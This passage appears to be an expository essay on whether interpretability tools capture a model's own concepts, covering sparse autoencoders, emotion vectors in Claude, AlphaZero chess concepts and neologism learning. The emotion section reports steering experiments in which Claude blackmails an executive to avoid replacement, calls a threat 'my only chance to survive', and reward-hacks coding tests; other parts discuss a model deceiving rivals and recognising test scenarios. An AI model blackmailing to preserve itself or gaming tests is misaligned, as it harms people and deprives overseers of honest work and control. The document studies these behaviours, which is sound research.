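A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders so that the total similarity was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

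Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, so increasing dictionary size did not bring the runs closer to a common list.

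In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The agreement may be higher partly because their dictionaries were smaller and because they compared only the directions in the dictionary.

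Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstructed activations and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Longer training reduced their share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Few of these features reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known directions to show how this could happen. They put 20 of the directions in a single plane, where many different sets of directions describe the same points. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, while features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This is the problem of the ring, although the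 researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

If we treat the seeds as informants in a pile sort, the stable features are the groups that nearly everyone makes. The unstable features are like the piles people might make from birds that range gradually from small to large, where each person divides the range in different places.

The comparison with human informants is limited because all of the seeds describe one model. The Menominee and European American fish experts sorted differently because they organised their own knowledge differently, whereas two seeds produce different features because the activations and the autoencoder's rules allow both results. Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. Cultural consensus analysis assumes that informants answer independently, but the runs use the same data and have the same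 assumptions about concepts built in.

An autoencoder's design can also raise agreement for reasons that have little to do with the model's own categories. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 81% of the features from a ReLU design were stable, compared with 52% for TopK at about the same sparsity. But the ReLU dictionary explained less of the variation in the activations, 83% compared with 89%. Telling every informant in a pile sort to make exactly three piles might raise agreement in a similar way.

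However, the stability of features depends partly on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features collapsed.

### Naming a feature "deception"

The features in the dictionary have no names. To name one, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Researchers have identified features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases this way, among others. Reading passages for 100,000 features by hand is impractical, so another language model usually writes the descriptions.

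Paulo and Belrose tested such descriptions by giving a model each description with 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The model had to identify which passages activated the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

Leask and colleagues used a different test for the parts of features such as the one for Einstein. They gave a model descriptions of the parts and had it pick which of five features the parts belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random features, few of which would have had anything to do with physics or Germany.

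A more serious problem is that features from the GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for their descriptions. Even a random network's activations depend on which words are in the text, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word, and a description that mentions that word will predict when the feature is active. A high score therefore shows that the description fits the passages, but not that the model has learned a category of that kind.

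Suppose a researcher finds a feature that activates most strongly on passages about spies, con artists and unfaithful husbands, and names it "deception". The names "stories about liars" and "words to do with lying" would probably score about as well, because most ordinary passages that fit one name fit the others. An overseer needs to know which name is right. The names imply different predictions when a model gives a false answer without mentioning lies, as Gemma-2-9B did to its rivals in Jayabahu's game, and when it honestly explains how a fraud works. Ordinary text contains few such cases, so the researcher would have to write them, and would first have to think of the competing names.

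Even a correctly named feature can miss cases. If the dictionary also had a feature for insider trading, that feature might absorb the deception involved, and the "deception" feature would stay inactive when the model hid an illegal trade. This example is invented, but the problem is why Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on features to track deceptive behaviour.

Training data also affects how easy features are to name. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared autoencoders trained on randomly chosen activations with ones trained on activations chosen to be as different as possible. Feature descriptions scored better with the varied activations in 79% of comparisons, but autoencoders trained on the random ones generally reconstructed the model's activations more accurately. Researchers who choose the autoencoder with the clearest feature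 names may therefore be choosing one that is less faithful to the model.

### Useful without being the model's own

Leask et al. and Paulo and Belrose both think that sparse autoencoders may still be useful, even though they don't produce a definitive list of a model's concepts.

Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues (October 2026) are good evidence for this defence. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million activations. Only 2% of features closely matched those in the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. But the small-data autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and their best single feature detected a concept chosen by the researchers about as well as the reference's best feature did.

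Some of the tests also changed the model's activations. In one, the researchers removed features linked to one class of text and checked whether this affected only that class. The results stayed close to the reference at every amount of data. Another test checked whether an intervention could change one attribute without disturbing the others, and more data did not consistently help there either. So two dictionaries with very few features in common can support similar interventions.

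These results are reassuring for a researcher who already knows what to look for. All of these tests start from concepts that people chose, and the researcher then searches the dictionary for matching features. The tests don't show that the dictionary would help anyone notice an unfamiliar distinction. The group of features for scientific uncertainty is better evidence of that, though it is one example and the researchers had to name it.

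Bhalla and colleagues report that steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle. The ring may explain why. Pushing an activation along the direction of a Wednesday feature moves it in a straight line that soon leaves the ring, whereas moving it along the curve towards Thursday gives a smooth change. They also note that researchers have used sparse autoencoders with some success to debug models in public use.

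An overseer auditing a model for deception learns more from finding a feature than from failing to find one. If removing a feature stops the model from giving false answers to its rivals, the overseer learns something about how the model deceives, even if an autoencoder trained from another seed would have divided the features differently. The overseer learns much less when the "deception" feature stays inactive, because the relevant activity may be in a more specific feature or missing from that dictionary.

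## Emotion concepts in Claude and who writes the word list

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder find features first and name them afterwards. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic worked in the opposite order. They began with names for emotions and looked for a direction in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to match each one. The names came from the researchers. As Anthropic writes in its summary of the work, "We compiled a list of 171 words". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that steering along the emotion directions changes the model's behavior, including how often it resorts to blackmail in a test.

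### From words to directions

The list runs from *afraid* to *worthless*. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of about 205,000 stories. Its instructions were to write about a character who feels the emotion, but not to use the word itself or its direct synonyms. In one story for *desperate*, a man whose rent check has bounced takes his headphones and games console to a pawn shop.

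The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each one, starting at the 50th token (a token is a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then calculated a difference-of-means vector for each emotion:

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

Here *m*ₑ is the average activation over the stories for emotion *e*, and *m* is the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Finally, the researchers removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

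This method contrasts each emotion with the rest of the list, so the choice of words affects every vector. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for intensity.

| Word | Average activation | Vector without *calm* on the list | Vector with *calm* on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
| angry | (−3, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−3, 3) |
| sad | (−3, −1) | (−2, −2) | (−3, −1) |
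| calm | (3, −3) | – | (3, −3) |

When the word list contains only *happy*, *sad* and *angry*, the *happy* vector has no intensity and makes the same angle with *angry* as with *sad*. Adding *calm* to the list gives *happy* some intensity and makes it the exact opposite of *sad*, although the model hasn't changed. A single word would matter much less in a list of 171, but a lopsided list could still shift all the vectors.

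### The shape of the emotion space

In Claude, the vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions, and joy and sadness point in roughly opposite ones. The direction along which the vectors vary most accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from panic to joy. The next accounts for 15% and roughly separates quiet, reflective states from intense ones. For the 45 words with published human ratings, the first direction correlated at 0.81 with pleasantness and the second at 0.66 with arousal. Psychologists have long used pleasantness and arousal as dimensions to describe human emotions.

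The researchers also used a clustering program to divide the vectors into ten groups, which Claude then named. The five least pleasant groups contain 116 of the 171 words, so the average the researchers subtracted was probably somewhat unpleasant. Most of the groups are what an English speaker would expect. One exception is "Competitive Pride", which combines *proud* and *triumphant* with *greedy*, *spiteful* and *vengeful*. Claude may group these emotions differently from most people, but the researchers chose the number of groups, and a different number might have separated these words.

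Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the overall shape surprising, and expected that simple word embeddings might give a similar one. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a related idea with fixed word vectors such as FastText's. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written from the same prompt. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story was enough to pick the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% by chance. Even when a word like *desperate* is banned, the other words in a story evidently still indicate the emotion.

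Word associations don't explain everything, though. In a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, raising the stated dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, with no other changes, increased the activity of the *terrified* vector in Claude's later layers. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't test cases like this, or the effects of steering.

Representing each emotion as a single direction may also be too simple. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reports that emotions lie along a curved structure in activation space, much as the days of the week form a ring.

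### Steering towards bliss and desperation

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the *blissful* vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the *hostile* vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

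They then steered along an emotion vector while the model processed the description of an activity. Steering with *blissful* raised scores by 212 points on average, and *hostile* lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means Claude would choose an activity about 77% of the time instead of half the time. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between the vector and preference.

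Part of this shift may come from Claude misreading the activities. When the researchers steered with *blissful* at the same strength and asked Claude to describe defrauding the elderly, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering can make the model worse at perceiving what it is reading.

The other experiments used much weaker steering. In the blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the coding test, it must write a function that passes tests no honest solution can pass. Cheating on such tests is called reward hacking. The table shows the results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with steering at 5% of the usual size of an activation.

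| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards *desperate* | 72% | 100% |
| Away from *desperate* | 0% | 0% |
| Towards *calm* | 0% | 0% |
| Away from *calm* | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from *desperate* to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The same change in steering for *calm* lowered the rate from about 65% to 10%.

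These effects are large and depend on which emotion the researchers used. Steering towards either *happy* or *sad* made blackmail less common, so not every emotion vector increases it. With *angry*, blackmail rose and then fell as the steering got stronger, because at high strengths Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. The blackmail results come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, since the finished model recognised the scenario as a test too readily to blackmail anyone.

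### Distinctions the list can't show

The experiments show that these directions affect Claude's behaviour, but not that Claude divides emotions where English words do. The method produces one vector per word, whatever distinctions Claude makes. If Claude treated *desperate*, *trapped* and *panicked* as the same emotion, the researchers would still get three vectors, though very similar ones. They would get no vector for a distinction that no word on the list marks. A fixed word list has the same drawback as showing speakers only colour chips, which left them unable to report that a word also described freshness.

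Letting the model supply more of the structure doesn't solve this problem if researchers still choose the words. A research note from Physics of AI arranges 135 emotion words, chosen by the researchers, into a hierarchy using a model's next-word probabilities. *Joy* counts as a parent of *optimism* if the model's probability for *joy* is high whenever its probability for *optimism* is high, but not the other way round.

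Steering can't show where the boundaries lie either. Suppose an unnamed direction drives reward hacking, and the *desperate* vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Moving an activation 0.05 along *desperate* then moves it 0.03 along the unnamed direction. Steering with any other word's vector that overlaps with that direction would also increase reward hacking. Researchers could test this by removing the overlap and steering with what is left, as Chanin and colleagues did with the feature for "short", but they would first have to find the unnamed direction.

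Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages that most strongly activated each vector fitted its name. This is a useful check on the 171 names, but it can't reveal whether any are missing from the list. The closest thing to a check independent of the list came from experiments in which the researchers' own categories turned out to be wrong.

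In one experiment, the researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and varied the emotions of the two separately. Claude represented the emotions of whoever was speaking with one set of directions and those of the other party with another set, almost at right angles to the first. Replacing the person and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers had to vary who was speaking to find this split, but it did not follow the division between human and assistant.

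In another experiment, the researchers looked for hidden emotions by writing dialogues in which a character feels one thing and shows another. The resulting vectors responded to people covering up an emotion, as in "I am not angry", so the researchers renamed them emotion deflection vectors. After they removed almost everything the word-list vectors could account for, the remainder still responded to similar passages. So Claude appears to represent something related to emotion that the 171 word-list vectors miss. But steering with the deflection vectors had little effect on blackmail.

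The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character didn't express it. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of scene, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so the researchers sensibly declined to treat it as one of the model's own categories.

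The researchers state several limits to their study. The vectors come from artificial stories and probably carry some traces of them, and linear methods could miss emotional states that last through a conversation. They can't rule out directions specific to the assistant, and many other factors contribute to blackmail and reward hacking. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

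### Is "desperate" the right word?

One can accept the steering results and still think the names are wrong. On this view, the vectors represent human emotions when Claude reads or writes about people, and the English words fit that use well enough. The same vectors also help Claude reconcile competing demands, and there the words are misleading. *Desperate* would then stand for pursuing a goal under tight constraints, *calm* for a limiter on the other emotions, and *nervous* for a check on whether an action fits the model's training.

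The main evidence is that steered models don't always act like people with those emotions. Desperate people often panic and reason badly, but Claude could still plan effectively when steered towards *desperate*. In the coding test, it noticed a pattern in the inputs and used a formula to pass, with no visible distress in its reasoning. Steering away from *nervous* increased blackmail, but Claude still talked about morality, arguing confidently that blackmail was justified.

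The blackmail transcripts fit this view less well. When the researchers steered towards *desperate*, Claude's reasoning became frantic, and it called a threat "my only chance to survive". The *desperate* vector was also highly active when a user in crisis wrote to Claude and when Claude urged them to get help. *Desperate* describes that conversation better than "pursuing a goal under constraints" does.

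*Urgency* might cover all of these cases. The *desperate* vector makes Claude more likely to write "urgent", and the list has no word for urgency. To separate urgency from desperation, researchers would need examples where only one applies. A surgeon with five minutes for a routine procedure is in a hurry but not desperate. A prisoner who has lost a final appeal may be desperate even with years left to wait.

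The arguments about *calm* and *nervous* are weaker. Calm people are less inclined to extremes and nervous people hesitate, so we would expect much of what happened from the ordinary meanings of the words. If *calm* works as a limiter, raising it should lower the activity of the other vectors, but we can't tell whether it does from Claude's behaviour alone.

The best evidence that human words fit poorly comes from the deflection vector for *desperate*. It was active when Claude worked on puzzles with several constraints, such as finding a word whose letter values add up to a given total. Claude has no obvious desperation to cover up there. The vector may track the search for a solution, or it may reflect some accidental property of the dialogues used to make it.

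### Free listing

With free lists, informants could supply the emotions themselves, in answer to a question such as "What emotions are there?" The researcher keeps each person's answers in order and scores each item's salience, which here means how readily it comes to mind rather than how much variation it accounts for. A common measure, Smith's *S*, gives an item this score for each list:

(*L* − *r* + 1) / *L*

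*L* is the length of an informant's list and *r* is the item's position in it. An item scores 0 for any informant who didn't list it, and its salience is its average score over all informants.

| Informant | Free list |
|---|---|
| Ana | anger, joy, fear, sadness |
| Ben | joy, anger |
| Cleo | love, joy, hunger |

In this invented example, joy scores 0.75, 1 and 0.67, which average to a salience of 0.81. Ana named anger first, but Cleo didn't name it at all, so it comes second with 0.50. Hunger scores only 0.11 and would probably disappear if the researcher kept just the most salient items.

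Cleo's answer would still show the researcher that somebody counts hunger as an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues mention hunger and fatigue as examples of other human concepts a model might represent. Hunger isn't on their list, but *tired*, *weary* and *sleepy* are.

The opening question still determines what kind of list the informant gives. A fieldworker who asks "What emotions are there?" assumes that the informant has a category of emotions, which may be no safer than asking for colours in a language that has no word for "colour". "How can a person feel?" would probably also elicit hunger and cold. The fieldworker could try both questions and compare the lists.

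When the researchers asked Claude how it felt, it answered "engaged and attentive" without steering and "engaged and curious" with steering towards *calm*. None of these three words is on the list of 171. They would be natural candidates for Claude to add, though they may only reflect how Anthropic trained it to talk about itself.

### One word from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a large survey of one-word answers, gives some idea of what free lists from models would contain. It began in July 2026 with 44 models and had reached 105 by October. Each model answered 96 short prompts, normally eight times per prompt. Most prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree", and one was "Name an emotion".

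Parikh doesn't discuss the emotion answers separately, but the models agreed closely on many other categories. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers for trees, and *hammer* made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Even when the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were *serendipity*.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first items in free lists that American students had written around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. The tasks differed, since the students knew they would name more than one thing, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

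The models' one-word answers tell us little about where their categories end. *Orange* was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The models surely count oranges as fruit, but they have a strong default, and asking for a single word rarely reveals anything else. A longer list would reveal more of the category, although it would probably still start with the defaults.

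Asking for something less obvious may only produce another default. When 44 of the models were asked for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were *durian* and 34% were *rambutan*. Wording also affects the answers. *Diamond* made up 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone". Among 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning first, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning, though switching reasoning on or off presumably doesn't change a model's categories.

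The defaults reflect something learned from ordinary text. Parikh examined open models at several stages of training. Before any instruction tuning, they ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, on sample answers then raised the popular answer's share from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer the question at all.

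To find where a category ends, a researcher has to ask about borderline members directly. In *Characterizing and Evaluating Working Emotion Vocabularies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Deas, Perez Mejia and colleagues asked models in English and Spanish whether a given term refers to an affective state, the paper's broad name for the states people use emotion words to describe. They also had models name the state expressed in a text and write texts that express a given state. Models that did well on one task didn't necessarily do well on another, so a model may use a word competently without counting it as an emotion. A researcher could check *hungry*, *curious* and *engaged* this way, but someone would first have to think of putting them on a list.

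## Chess concepts and new words for what has no human name

The list of 171 emotion words could only pick out distinctions that English already marks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human vocabulary limits the study of AI models in general. They start from the premise that some concepts are held only by people, some only by machines, and that even those both seem to have would probably differ on close inspection. They want researchers to develop new words (neologisms) for human concepts that models should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

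### Why not use the words we have?

A familiar name can make a machine's concept look more human than it is. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give it a new label, such as *sentiment* with a small M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same advice would apply to the "deception" feature and the *desperate* vector.

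They also think words keep descriptions at a useful level of detail. People would almost never reuse a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as broad as *thing* gives the listener very little information. *Doomscroll* caught on because it is more general than the first and more specific than the second.

One objection the paper answers is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that machines with superhuman abilities will probably move further from our concepts, since they will know things we don't. The triad studies give this reply a little support, because GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some much weaker models did. Hewitt and colleagues also respond to people who want a complete map of a model's parts, pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and still can't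 explain the worm. They ask people who want an exact mechanical account with no abstraction whether it should describe layers, code or atoms.

The last and most serious objection is that we don't need new words if a long enough string of ordinary words can describe any concept. The paper concedes that such a description may always be possible, but says it would be too clumsy to use. We also couldn't form *courthouse* or *houseboat* without the word *house*. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. A stronger case would need a machine concept that experts struggle to describe at all, and chess may provide some.

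### A plan and the plans it beat

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless reports that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. Human concepts may be less prominent in the layers where a network makes its final decisions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers might hold unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

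Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint October 2023). Their method relies on how AlphaZero chooses a move, which is by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

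1. The researchers took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in training that mattered there.
2. For each position, they collected the activations along the preferred line and along several rejected lines that branched off at different moves.
3. They looked for a vector that scored the preferred line higher than the rejected ones at every step, using as few non-zero numbers as possible.
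4. They searched for other positions where the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. These positions, called prototypes, became the examples of the concept.

In symbols, the third step makes Σ|*v*ₖ| as small as possible while keeping

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *v* is the vector, *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation on a rejected one. The calculation also needs some minimum gap between the two sides, because otherwise a vector of zeros would do. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

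Here is an invented case with two numbers per activation and a minimum gap of 1.

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (3, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| 3 | (5, 4) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

The vector (1, 0) qualifies because it gives the preferred line leads of 2, 1 and 3 over the three steps. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step. The candidate concept is therefore whatever the first number measures.

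This resembles a contrast pair, except that AlphaZero supplies both sides and the preference between them, so nobody has to say what the contrast is about. But one of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 numbers per position, far more than the constraints a single position supplies, so many vectors must fit each plan. Favoring vectors with few non-zero numbers selects one of them, much as a sparsity penalty selects one dictionary, and that vector may not be the one AlphaZero uses.

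### Teachable and new

Most of the vectors were probably useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of the concept's prototypes and was then tested on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. In the examples the paper shows, students trained on prototypes improved much more on the concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more than those students on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught some general chess skill along with the concept.

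The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for its own games, and then from the same number of main directions in its activations for grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

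The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with the games people have played, which don't reflect everything people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, normally with four puzzles per concept in each test. The player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

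| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts in this way should give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The improvement is probably still real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

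It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas routinely. A better check would be to teach players one concept and test them on another. If their scores rose as much on the untaught concept as on the taught one, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style rather than a particular concept.

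One concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to give up a pawn right in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, called the concept "not natural", and improved from zero out of four to two out of four on it.

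Schut and colleagues describe the two plans as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends. They warn that this description may be incomplete and admit that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious. They also found connections between the vector and the human-labelled concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, which any club player knows. The concept may therefore be a new combination of old ideas, or it may be two separate ideas that one vector happens to fit.

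### Training one new word

Language models can answer questions about their concepts, and neologism learning uses this ability. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A language model first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers.

1. The researchers added a new word to the model's vocabulary. We can write one as *~short*. Its embedding started as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, either *accurate* or *single*.
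2. They took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a *~short* answer". A stronger model wrote three suitable answers to each question, which made 2,100 training examples. Each came with a rejected answer, typical of what Gemma would normally write.
3. They froze the whole model and adjusted only the new embedding, so that the new word made the suitable answers more likely.
4. They asked Gemma what the word meant. They call this self-verbalisation.
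5. They removed the new word from the request, put Gemma's description in its place, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

For the third step, let *C* be the rise in the log probability of the suitable answer since training began, and *R* the rise for the rejected one. The loss is then essentially

loss = −log *σ*(*β*(*C* − *R*)) − log *σ*(*βC*)

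where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *β* is a constant. The first part rewards the new word for favouring the suitable answer over the rejected one. The word could achieve that by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer fell further, and the second part discourages this.

Training changes only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The rest of the model stays frozen, so Gemma behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent, and any description it gives of the word must come from how the unchanged model processes those numbers. Gemma never saw a description of the word during training.

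### How "lack" came to mean short

One of the new words stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its output wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed *no*, *lack*, *absence*, *void* and others. The researchers still tested *lack* by asking the original Gemma, which did not have the new word, to "Give me a lack answer."

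The word *lack* cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced a list of ingredients followed by "Repeat." The word also worked on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call *lack* a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to human readers but has a similar effect on models.

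To compare results across concepts, they calculated how much of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples each word or description closed:

gap closed = (score − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

The word *lack* reduced the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so *lack* closed 65% of the gap. Gemma also suggested *record* for the same concept, but a "record answer" still averaged 42.8 sentences, so an odd word in that position doesn't always shorten the answer.

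It is less clear whether *lack* is a synonym only for machines. Nobody would think of it as a synonym for *brief*, but the two words are somewhat related. A person asked for "a lack answer" would be puzzled, but might well guess that something should be missing and write less.

The table shows the share of the gap closed for all seven simple concepts. The full description is an instruction that Gemini wrote after reading Gemma's answers to 12 questions about the new word.

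| Concept | New word | Full description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words work well, and the full descriptions are nearly as effective on average, which is impressive for a small model that had learned only from examples. Single synonyms are much weaker, and some seem to describe the word that the new word's embedding was copied from rather than what it came to mean in training. For frequent use of "like", Gemma offered *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated* and *single*, and the new word's embedding had started as a copy of *single*. Training the same concept from several starting words would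 show which parts of Gemma's answers come from the training.

The result for wrong answers reveals a weakness in plug-in evaluation. The training answers came from a model told to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description that closed 127% of the gap calls for answers like a randomly chosen word or "a random string of characters". Following it would certainly produce wrong answers, but of a different kind from the training answers. The evaluation scored only wrongness, so it didn't capture this difference. A good plug-in score shows that a description is enough to produce the measured effect, but does not show that the description is what the word means to the model.

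Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and *~kidmode*, their word for answers suited to schoolchildren, closed 69.2%. The plain English instructions behind the training data closed about as much of the gap for short answers (94.8%) and more for answers for schoolchildren (85.7%), so these two concepts hardly needed new words.

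Hewitt and colleagues prevented Gemma from writing its new words, but Park and colleagues put no such restriction on Mistral. When they asked it to describe *~kidmode* answers, it sometimes produced invented words such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and explained the second as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write *~kidmode*, which Mistral had never learned to produce, rather than new words for concepts that English lacks.

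### Who decides what the word means?

In most of these experiments, people chose the concept before training began. The examples of flattery, for instance, came from a researcher's instruction to flatter the user. Gemma's description could then show how it interprets those examples, but it could not reveal a category that nobody had thought of. In a few experiments, the concept depended more on the model.

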